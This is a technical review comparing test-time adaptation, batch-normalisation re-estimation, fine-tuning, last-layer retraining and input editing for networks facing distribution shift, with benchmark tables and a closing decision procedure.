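Nearly all of the gain came from one group of compounds with strong visible effects and many training images, where accuracy rose from 46.5% to 64.6%. For the other two groups, the unchanged network scored 1.2% and 0.2%, and no method on the leaderboard overcame the shortage of training images. Tent raised accuracy further in the first group but not in the other two. DANN, which trains a network to produce similar features for every laboratory, scored 17.0% overall, slightly below the unchanged network.

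Sorting images by plate is not enough if there are too few images. *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening* (2026) varied the batch size on RxRx1 and found that methods that compute new statistics need large, varied batches. A laboratory would have to collect such a batch before making any predictions, and could not use these methods reliably on single images. Networks with frozen statistics had the same accuracy at every batch size.

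In agriculture and wildlife monitoring, re-estimation went badly in the earlier tests on rice leaves and on TerraIncognita's animal photographs.

Some field studies suggest that the best method depends on how the target data differ from the source data. *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts* (Turnbull, Grover and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on one collection of faces and tested them on others with different people, collection methods and labelling standards. Adaptation improved performance by up to 11.34%. Tent and SAR did best on clean target data, and T3A did best when the collections differed more. When the target data were noisier than the source data, the largest gains came from SHOT, which adjusts the whole feature extractor on an unlabelled target set.

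Results on medical images vary similarly. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) compared 20 methods for outlining organs and lesions on seven kinds of image, including MRI, ultrasound and chest X-rays. Several methods performed much worse when the images came from a very different hospital or device. Large shifts between hospitals are the reason to adapt, so a good average across milder shifts would do little to make up for these failures.

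### How well corruption tests predict performance in use

Corruption benchmarks are a reasonable guide to shifts that affect every image alike, such as a blurry lens, but a poor guide to field data in general. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C keep the original objects, classes and labels, and the usual tests apply one corruption at a time. Images from a new region or laboratory may differ in several of these respects at once.

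Success on one natural shift may not carry over to another. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* tested methods that use unlabelled images during training. All but one beat standard training on DomainNet's shift from photographs to sketches, but most did not on WILDS, even after careful tuning. These methods retrain the network, so the results don't measure post-hoc correction directly, but they show that unlabelled data can help on a standard benchmark and be less useful elsewhere.

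A benchmark is more informative if it resembles the expected shift. Rusak and colleagues ranked seven ResNet-50 networks by their error before any adaptation. For every style in ImageNet-D except real photographs, the ranking was closer to the one on ImageNet-R than to the one on ImageNet-C. Results on ImageNet-R are therefore a better guide for someone planning to use a network on drawings, even though results on ImageNet-C are far more common.

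Nearly all of these results come from images. The one test on tabular data, with Criteo's randomised advertising records, used an artificial corruption, so it does not show how well re-estimation would work under a real change in what people click on.

### Harm that averages hide

A benchmark average gives every condition the same weight, but a camera may spend most of its life in mild ones. Suppose 99% of its images resemble the mildest brightness condition of CIFAR-10-C and 1% have the most severe impulse noise, with each kind arriving in its own batches. Re-estimation loses 0.79 points on the first kind and gains 36.65 on the second, so the overall change is

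0.99 × (−0.79) + 0.01 × 36.65 = −0.42 points.

Re-estimation gains an average of 12.2 points on the benchmark, but it would give a net benefit only if the noise affected more than about 2% of the images.

An average over different kinds of image can hide much larger losses. Rusak and colleagues also applied pseudo-labelling to EfficientNet-L2, a much larger network, on ImageNet-D. The error fell from 45.0% to 37.9% on clip art but rose from 77.9% to 94.3% on infographics. The average score, computed in the same way as the mCE, was 67.2% both before and after adaptation.

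Fan and colleagues added about 88,000 renditions, sketches and hard photographs to a stream of 750,000 corrupted images. This lowered Tent's accuracy with ViT-Base from 63.2% to 61.0%, and the unchanged network's from 55.5% to 54.2%. If accuracy on the corrupted images was the same in both streams, Tent scored about 42% on the added images, the unchanged network about 43% and MoETTA about 47%. Tent's lead of 6.8 points over the unchanged network on the combined stream would then come entirely from the corrupted images. These estimates are rough, because a change of 0.1 points in accuracy on the corrupted images would move them by almost a point.

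Zhang and colleagues measure harm by adding up the accuracy losses on batches that got worse, without subtracting the gains on others. When PACS images arrived grouped by class, re-estimation with mirrored images lowered overall accuracy by 28.3 points. The losses alone came to 32.4 points, so other batches must have gained about four. Using a few labels to decide when to apply a change can avoid much of this harm. On VLCS, one change lost 11.3 points when applied to every batch, but 0.4 when labels were used to choose the batches. Choosing this way can also reduce gains. On ImageNet-C, it cut the gain from one change from 1.4 points to 0.6.

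Accuracy can also stay the same while the basis for a prediction changes. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (2026) examined explanations of predictions about tissue images. Doctors may use these explanations to check a result. Adaptation changed the explanations, and how much depended on the network and the shift. Stronger adaptation changed them more. The study recommends measuring accuracy, calibration and the stability of explanations together.

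### The results side by side

The table shows each result as a change in accuracy, in percentage points, except for the rice leaves, where the measure was macro-F1. Each range spans the results for the networks in the last column.

| Shift | Method | Result | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate corruptions, CIFAR-10-C | Re-estimation | +12.2, worse in 7 conditions | 75 conditions, 1 network |
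| Separate corruptions, CIFAR-10-C | Tent | +13.3, worse in 6 conditions | 75 conditions, 1 network |
| Shuffled corruptions, ImageNet-C | Re-estimation | +0.2 | 1 network |
| Shuffled corruptions, ImageNet-C | MoETTA | +12.6 | 1 network (ConvNeXt), 3 runs |
| Renditions, ImageNet-R | Re-estimation | +1.8 to +5.3 | 8 networks |
| Clip art, ImageNet-D | Re-estimation | +3.5 to +6.5 | 7 networks |
| Real photographs, ImageNet-D | Re-estimation | −3.4 to −1.0 | 7 networks |
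| Mixed styles, PACS | Re-estimation | +11.9 | 1 dataset |
| Mixed styles, OfficeHome | Re-estimation | −0.4 | 1 dataset |
| Repeated collection, ImageNet-V2 | Re-estimation | −3.7, or no change with large batches | 2 studies |
| Repeated collection, CIFAR-10.1 | Re-estimation | −6.2 | 1 dataset |
| New poses and backgrounds, ObjectNet | Re-estimation | +2.2 | 1 network |
| Hard photographs, ImageNet-A | Re-estimation | +0.1 | 1 network |
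| Misleading backgrounds, Waterbirds | Re-estimation | −9.0 | 1 dataset |
| Strong label shift | Re-estimation | −70.0 | 1 setting |
| New hospitals, Camelyon17 | Re-estimation | +2.2 and +24.9 | 2 hospitals, 1 network |
| New experiments, RxRx1 | Re-estimation | −0.3 | 1 network |
| New laboratories, BatchBench | Re-estimation for each plate | +6.9 | 4 laboratories |
| Later satellite images, FMoW | Re-estimation | −1.1 | 1 network |
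| New camera sites, TerraIncognita | Re-estimation | −5.3 and −3.5 | 2 networks |
| New photo collections, rice leaves | Re-estimation | Worse in 13 tests | 18 tests, 3 networks |

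## Correction compared with fine-tuning and retraining

The results so far compare a corrected network with the same network left unchanged. Instead of correcting the network, its owner could label some target images and fine-tune it, retrain it, replace it with a more robust one, or alter the images before the network processes them. Each of these can work better than a correction, but most require more resources.

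### What each option costs

| Option | Target labels | Extra computing | What to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-estimate statistics once and freeze them | None | One pass over 100 images or more | One new network |
| Tent | None | A gradient step on every batch | A new network after every batch |
| Retrain the last layer | A small balanced set | Minutes | One new network |
| Fine-tune all weights | Often 100 or more per class | Many passes over the labelled images | One new network |
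| Retrain from scratch | Usually thousands | The full cost of training | One new network |
| Alter each input | None | An extra network for every image | The extra network and the two together |

The figure for fine-tuning all weights comes from earlier work cited in *Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022). With fewer images, a network with millions of adjustable weights can memorise them.

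Frozen statistics add no delay once the owner has computed them. Recomputing them for every batch slows ResNet-50 only slightly, but Tent more than doubles the model's time per batch. Running ViT-Base with Tent also takes about four times as much memory as running it unchanged. Fine-tuning all the weights with Adam, a common optimiser, takes about 1 GB more memory than Tent, because Adam needs a gradient and two running averages for each of the 86 million weights.

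Restoring a saved copy of the old values undoes any of these changes. For ResNet-50, a copy of the normalisation statistics takes about 0.2 MB and a copy of the whole network about 100 MB, so storage is rarely a reason to prefer one option over another.

Willis and Oala (2021), in *Post-hoc Domain Adaptation via Guided Data Homogenization*, warn that adjusting a deployed model's parameters jeopardises any safety certification it already has. A correction that changes only a few numbers has the same problem, since new statistics can alter any prediction. If the correction is then frozen, the certifier at least has one fixed network to test, whereas Tent changes the network after every batch.

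### Twenty labelled images or none

Zhang and colleagues tested how much a few labels add. Their method, LCCS, mixes the stored statistics of each batch normalisation layer with those of the labelled target images:

new mean = a × source mean + b × target mean

new standard deviation = c × source standard deviation + d × target standard deviation

Gradient descent sets a, b, c and d for each layer to reduce the network's loss on the labelled images. ResNet-50 has only 212 of these numbers, so a few images can be enough to set them. The full method mixes in several sets of target statistics. With five or more labelled images per class, it also replaces the last layer with a rule that picks the class whose average features are nearest to the image's.

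The table shows accuracy on the Camelyon17 dataset and average precision on the VisDA dataset, both in percent. Camelyon17 has two classes, so ten labels per class means 20 images. In VisDA, networks train on computer-generated pictures of 12 kinds of object and then classify real photographs.

| Method | Camelyon17 | VisDA |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged network | 70.3 | 64.7 |
| Re-estimation on the unlabelled stream | 89.9 | 60.7 |
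| Re-estimation on 10 images per class, ignoring their labels | 90.2 | 61.8 |
| LCCS, 1 label per class | 76.6 | 67.8 |
| LCCS, 5 labels per class | 88.3 | 76.0 |
| LCCS, 10 labels per class | 90.2 | 79.2 |

On Camelyon17, re-estimation from the same 20 images without their labels gave the same accuracy as using the labels, although someone would need the labels to pick ten images from each class. On VisDA, re-estimation made the network worse, while using 120 labels raised its score by 14.5 points. LCCS with the original last layer scored 72.5%, so nearly half of that gain came from the new classification rule.

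Labels also help the owner avoid bad settings. Tent scored 91.4% on Camelyon17 with one optimiser and 64.1% with another, and on VisDA the two scores were 65.7% and 26.5%. Without labels, the owner could not have reliably told which optimiser was better.

LCCS is also less sensitive to the class mix of the stream, because it finishes adapting before it is used. On a version of PACS in which the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest, the unchanged network scored 76.9%, re-estimation 66.6%, and LCCS with ten labels per class 84.3%.

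A large unlabelled set can sometimes replace a small labelled one. On Office-31, LCCS averaged 88.9% accuracy with five labels per class, and SHOT averaged 88.5% using the whole target set without labels. On the harder OfficeHome, SHOT scored 71.8% and LCCS scored 67.8%.

### Starting from a more robust network

Re-estimation is often used to improve a network that was trained without shifts in mind. Training on deliberately altered images can help more. DeepAugment alters training images by passing them through distorted image-to-image networks, and AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of each image. Schneider and colleagues tested networks trained with these methods. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C in percent.

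| Network | Unchanged | Re-estimated |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 39.2 | 50.7 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 48.3 | 59.8 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 52.6 | 61.2 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 58.1 | 64.5 |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment and AugMix | 65.2 | 70.3 |

A ResNet-50 trained with both methods was more accurate without correction than the ordinary ResNet-50 was after correction. Re-estimation still added 6.4 points, bringing its accuracy to 64.5%. If the two gains had been independent, accuracy would have reached 69.6%, so robust training and re-estimation partly correct the same errors. If a robust version of a network is available to download, using it is therefore the better first step, and re-estimation is worth considering after that.

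### Models trained on very large datasets

Re-estimation may give no further benefit to networks trained on very large datasets. It did not improve networks trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and it made the EfficientNet trained with 300 million extra images worse.

Large-scale training may make new statistics useless, but other corrections can still help networks trained this way. Rusak and colleagues found that entropy minimisation and pseudo-labelling improved networks of many architectures, sizes and kinds of pre-training. Their best result on ImageNet-C, an mCE of 22.0, came from EfficientNet-L2, which had also been trained on a very large set of extra images.

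These networks date from 2021 or earlier. The models of 2025 and 2026 are often multimodal: a vision encoder turns an image into a sequence of tokens, and a language model reads them and writes an answer. Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, tested three of them on 765 multiple-choice questions about real-world scenes, with the 15 usual corruptions at the highest severity. They corrected each token's activations x inside the vision encoder by

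μₛ + (σₛ/σₜ)(x − μₜ),

with a separate mean and standard deviation for each token position. This does for a transformer roughly what re-estimation does for batch normalisation. A weighted version reduces the correction in layers whose statistics have moved little. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Clean images | Corrupted images | Corrected | Corrected, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
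| InternVL3-2B | 62.5 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.6 | 53.3 | 51.6 | 54.4 |
| Ovis2-4B | 69.4 | 59.0 | 60.6 | 60.6 |

The models still lose 8 to 12 points to corruption, so large-scale training has not solved the problem. The weighted correction recovers only 9% to 15% of the loss. The main exception is low contrast, where the average gain is 5.7 points.

To find the cause, Piórczyński and colleagues also averaged the tokens of each image into one vector. The same kind of correction then recovered most of the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on these vectors. The average shift can therefore be corrected, but the language model receives every token, and the individual tokens move in nearly unrelated directions. Even a small network trained on pairs of clean and corrupted tokens, which a model's owner would not have during use, recovered at most a quarter of the loss.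 All three models are small, and nobody has yet shown whether the result holds for much larger ones.

CLIP-like models, by contrast, reduce an image to one vector. They lose a lot of accuracy on corrupted images, but corrections such as ADAPT recover some of it. Tent is a poor choice for them. In *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026), CLIP with Tent reached a mean accuracy of only 25.2%, and entropy minimisation made it confident in wrong answers on corrupted images.

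### Choosing which layers to fine-tune

An owner with a few labelled images can fine-tune part of the network instead of all of it. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) tuned one group of layers at a time, froze the rest, and found that the best group depended on the shift. For corrupted CIFAR-10 images, tuning the first block worked best and beat tuning all the weights by almost three points. A middle block was best for classes with new subtypes, such as different vegetables, and the last layer was best for misleading cues.

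Two field datasets followed the same pattern. The table shows CLIP's accuracy in percent. Camelyon17's hospitals differ mainly in the colour and lighting of their images, while FMoW's regions differ in the shape and spacing of buildings.

| Layers tuned | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 35.5 |
| All | 92.3 | 38.9 |
| Embedding (the first layer) | 95.6 | 36.0 |
| First three | 92.5 | 39.8 |
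| Last three | 87.5 | 44.9 |
| Last | 90.1 | 36.9 |

Lee and colleagues suggest that a shift usually changes one stage in how images are produced, so only the matching part of the network is wrong. Changing the other layers then has no benefit, and with few images it can make the network lose useful features. On corrupted images, the advantage of tuning only the matching part over full fine-tuning shrank as the number of labelled images grew. Lee and colleagues also used extra labelled target images to choose the learning rate and decide when to stop training, so these results required more labels than the training sets contained.

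The choice of which layers to adapt matters even more without labels. Lee and colleagues used entropy minimisation to adapt a network to ImageNet-C one image at a time, keeping each update. Adapting all the layers reduced its accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while adapting only the first block raised it to 49.0%.

### Retraining the last layer

Retraining only the last layer is often enough to correct a network that relies on misleading cues, because the earlier layers have already learned the right features. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on Waterbirds images in which every waterbird was over water and every landbird over land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

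Their method, deep feature reweighting, replaces the last layer with one trained on labelled examples in which all combinations of class and misleading cue are equally common. The table shows accuracy in percent. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the cue is gender. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic comments, and the cue is any mention of groups such as women or Muslims.

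| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The average accuracies weight each group by its share of the training data, where the cue usually works, so they fall when the network stops using the cue. Re-estimation, by contrast, lowered accuracy on Waterbirds by nine points.

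Retraining the last layer helps much less with corruptions. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained ResNet-50's last layer on ordinary and stylised ImageNet images, which took minutes on one graphics card. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points on ImageNet-R and by 0.9 on ImageNet-C, where re-estimation added 11.5. Training all the layers on the same images added 5.9 points on ImageNet-C, so most of that gain requires changing the network's features.

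A new last layer does not necessarily stop the network from relying on the cue, either. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group, but that the network remains susceptible to misleading cues.

### When a small change is not enough

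Networks that simulate physics can need deeper changes. In *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?*, Pochinapeddi, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 254,909 simulations of air flowing around one family of wing shapes, then gave it 1,000 simulations of a second family. The table shows the average error in predicted lift.

| Method | Share of weights trained | Lift error |
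|---|---|---|
| Unchanged network | 0% | 0.495 |
| Normalisation and last layer | 0.05% | 0.057 |
| New network, trained from scratch | 100% | 0.054 |
| Frozen network with added adapters | 5% extra | 0.041 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 0.039 |

Tuning the normalisation and last layer removed almost nine tenths of the error, but a new network trained only on the 1,000 simulations did slightly better, so the shift involved more than the scale of existing features. Those features were still useful. Adapters on the frozen network did nearly as well as full fine-tuning, while adapters on an untrained frozen network had an error of 0.112.

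The old network became less useful as target data increased. With 1,000 target simulations, fine-tuning it was as good as training a new network on about 3,250. With 10,000, the advantage was only a factor of 1.4, and with all 36,412 the two approaches had almost the same error. These are regression results from one kind of network, so the point at which training a new network catches up could be very different for images.

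Fine-tuning on source data can also damage features that the target task needs. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Self-Supervised Vision Backbones Survives Distribution Shift*, Chelouche, Dobias and colleagues (2026) trained DINOv3, a general image model, to recognise human activities such as walking and falling from radar signals. They then froze its features and trained a new last layer on ten labelled target examples per class. The table shows accuracy in percent.

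| Shift | Original DINOv3 features | All weights fine-tuned on source | Small adapters (3% of weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | 64.7 | 82.1 | 77.5 |
| People moving across the radar beam | 38.2 | 81.4 | 83.6 |
| Different radar, place and people | 63.9 | 30.9 | 66.9 |

Full fine-tuning was best for the mildest shift and by far the worst for the largest. It was also the best of the three on new people from the source datasets, so a test on source data would have favoured the version that did worst under the largest shift. The adapters were never far behind and are the safer choice when the future shift is unknown.

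### Losing old skills

Tuning few parameters does not guarantee that a network keeps its old skills. *Adapt, But Don't Forget* (Khan, Ganeriwala and colleagues, 2025) tuned fewer than 2,000 bias terms in a network that finds road lanes. After tuning on a second set of road images, the network scored 78.6 out of 100 on the original roads. After tuning on airport taxiways, its score on the original roads fell to 19.2, and it scored only 21.2 on the taxiways.

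Taxiway markings run down the centre of the image, while road lanes run along the sides, so a threshold that suits one can be wrong for the other. Tuning about 430,000 parameters raised the taxiway score to 76.9. To avoid forgetting, Khan and colleagues give each dataset its own copy of the later layers and train a small classifier to choose between the copies. This works like storing separate normalisation statistics for each domain, and it shares the weakness that a new kind of image may go to the wrong copy.

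### Changing the input and leaving the network alone

Willis and Oala put a small image-correcting network in front of the original one. They train it to make the target images produce the means and variances stored in the original network's batch normalisation layers. For each layer, the loss is

‖μₛ − μₜ‖ + ‖σₛ² − σₜ²‖.

Willis and Oala's method uses the same information as re-estimation but changes the images instead of the stored statistics. They trained the correcting network on 512 CIFAR-10 images to which they had added noise and a random blur-like distortion. On new distorted images, accuracy was 26.6% without correction and 84.5% with it, compared with 93.2% on undistorted images. Adding labels to the training raised accuracy to 88.2%. Training on labels alone reached only 77.9%, because the correcting network memorised the 512 images, so the stored statistics helped more than the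 labels in this test. Willis and Oala did not compare their method with re-estimation, which would be simpler wherever the owner is allowed to change the network.

A general image-editing model can correct images without training on target data. *Test-Time Modification* (Jadon, Niemeijer and Asano, 2025) guides the editor with a written description of the source data. For a network trained on clear daytime streets, the instruction is to turn each scene into a bright, dry day and keep every object in place. The first four rows of the table show how well the predicted regions for road, car and so on overlap with the true ones, averaged over five networks. The last row shows ResNet-50's accuracy. All figures are percentages for the better of the two editors tested, except for ImageNet-R, where only one was used.

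| Target images | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Night streets (Dark Zurich) | 28.6 | 46.3 |
| Night streets in other places (BDD100K-Night) | 29.7 | 44.3 |
| Fog, rain, snow and night (ACDC) | 50.4 | 61.4 |
| Other places and mixed weather (BDD100K) | 51.8 | 54.2 |
| Renditions (ImageNet-R) | 36.1 | 60.8 |

The gain on ImageNet-R is far larger than the four points from re-estimation, and the result is well above the 46.8% of a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. Part of the gain may come from what the editor learned about objects in its own training, because turning a drawing of a dog into a realistic dog involves recognising the dog. On BDD100K, where the main shift is in location, the other editor brought no gain.

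Image editors can also remove or invent objects. One editor removed a car from the road when given a poorly written instruction. Jadon and colleagues therefore average the predictions for the original and edited street images. For the strongest network on ACDC, using one editor's images alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while averaging raised it by 3.8 points.

One large editor took 90.5 seconds per image on an Nvidia A100 graphics card. A much smaller one took two seconds, or 0.4 seconds on a newer B200 card, and did better on night streets. Even 0.4 seconds is too slow for a car that needs a decision from every video frame, though it is fast enough for a clinic's images.

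### A decision procedure

The evidence supports the following order, although no study has tested the whole procedure.

1. Estimate how much accuracy the network has lost, preferably with about 100 labelled target images. If the loss is small, leave the network alone. Re-estimation reduced accuracy on mild brightness changes, on CIFAR-10.1 and, with batches of 100, on ImageNet-V2.
2. Look for a more robust network for the same task. For corruptions the evidence is strong, since robust training alone gained more than re-estimation did. For field data it is much weaker.
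3. If one effect changes every image in much the same way, the class mix is normal and the network uses batch normalisation, re-estimate the statistics on at least 100 shuffled images and freeze them. This is the best-supported correction. It improved all 25 networks tested on ImageNet-C and helped in 68 of 75 conditions on CIFAR-10-C. On field data, it worked on Camelyon17 but failed on several other datasets.
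4. If the shift is of the same kind but the network has no batch normalisation, subtract the average features, as NEO does. For three vision transformers, the average gain was two to four points. For multimodal models that generate text, matching statistics has recovered little.
5. If only the class proportions have changed, adjust the last layer's scores and leave the statistics alone. Bayes' rule makes this exact when the new proportions are known. Estimated proportions can be badly wrong if the inputs have changed as well.
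6. If the network relies on a misleading cue, collect labelled examples in which the cue points the wrong way and retrain the last layer. Results on standard benchmarks are good, but the medical study is a reason to test each group separately afterwards.
7. If the content is new, or a correction has failed, label five to ten images per class and compare LCCS, fine-tuning one group of layers, and small adapters. LCCS did well on several image datasets, but the airflow study shows that tuning normalisation can be too little.
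8. With thousands of labelled examples, include full fine-tuning and training from scratch in the comparison. The evidence on when a new network catches up comes mainly from the airflow study.
9. If nobody may change the network, alter its inputs. The evidence covers artificial distortions, street scenes and renditions, and the delay may rule this out.

Before replacing the original network, the owner should compare it with the new version on labelled images where their predictions differ. These should include images from mild conditions and from the source data if the network still has to handle them. If the new version is not correct more often than the original on these images, the owner should keep the original.
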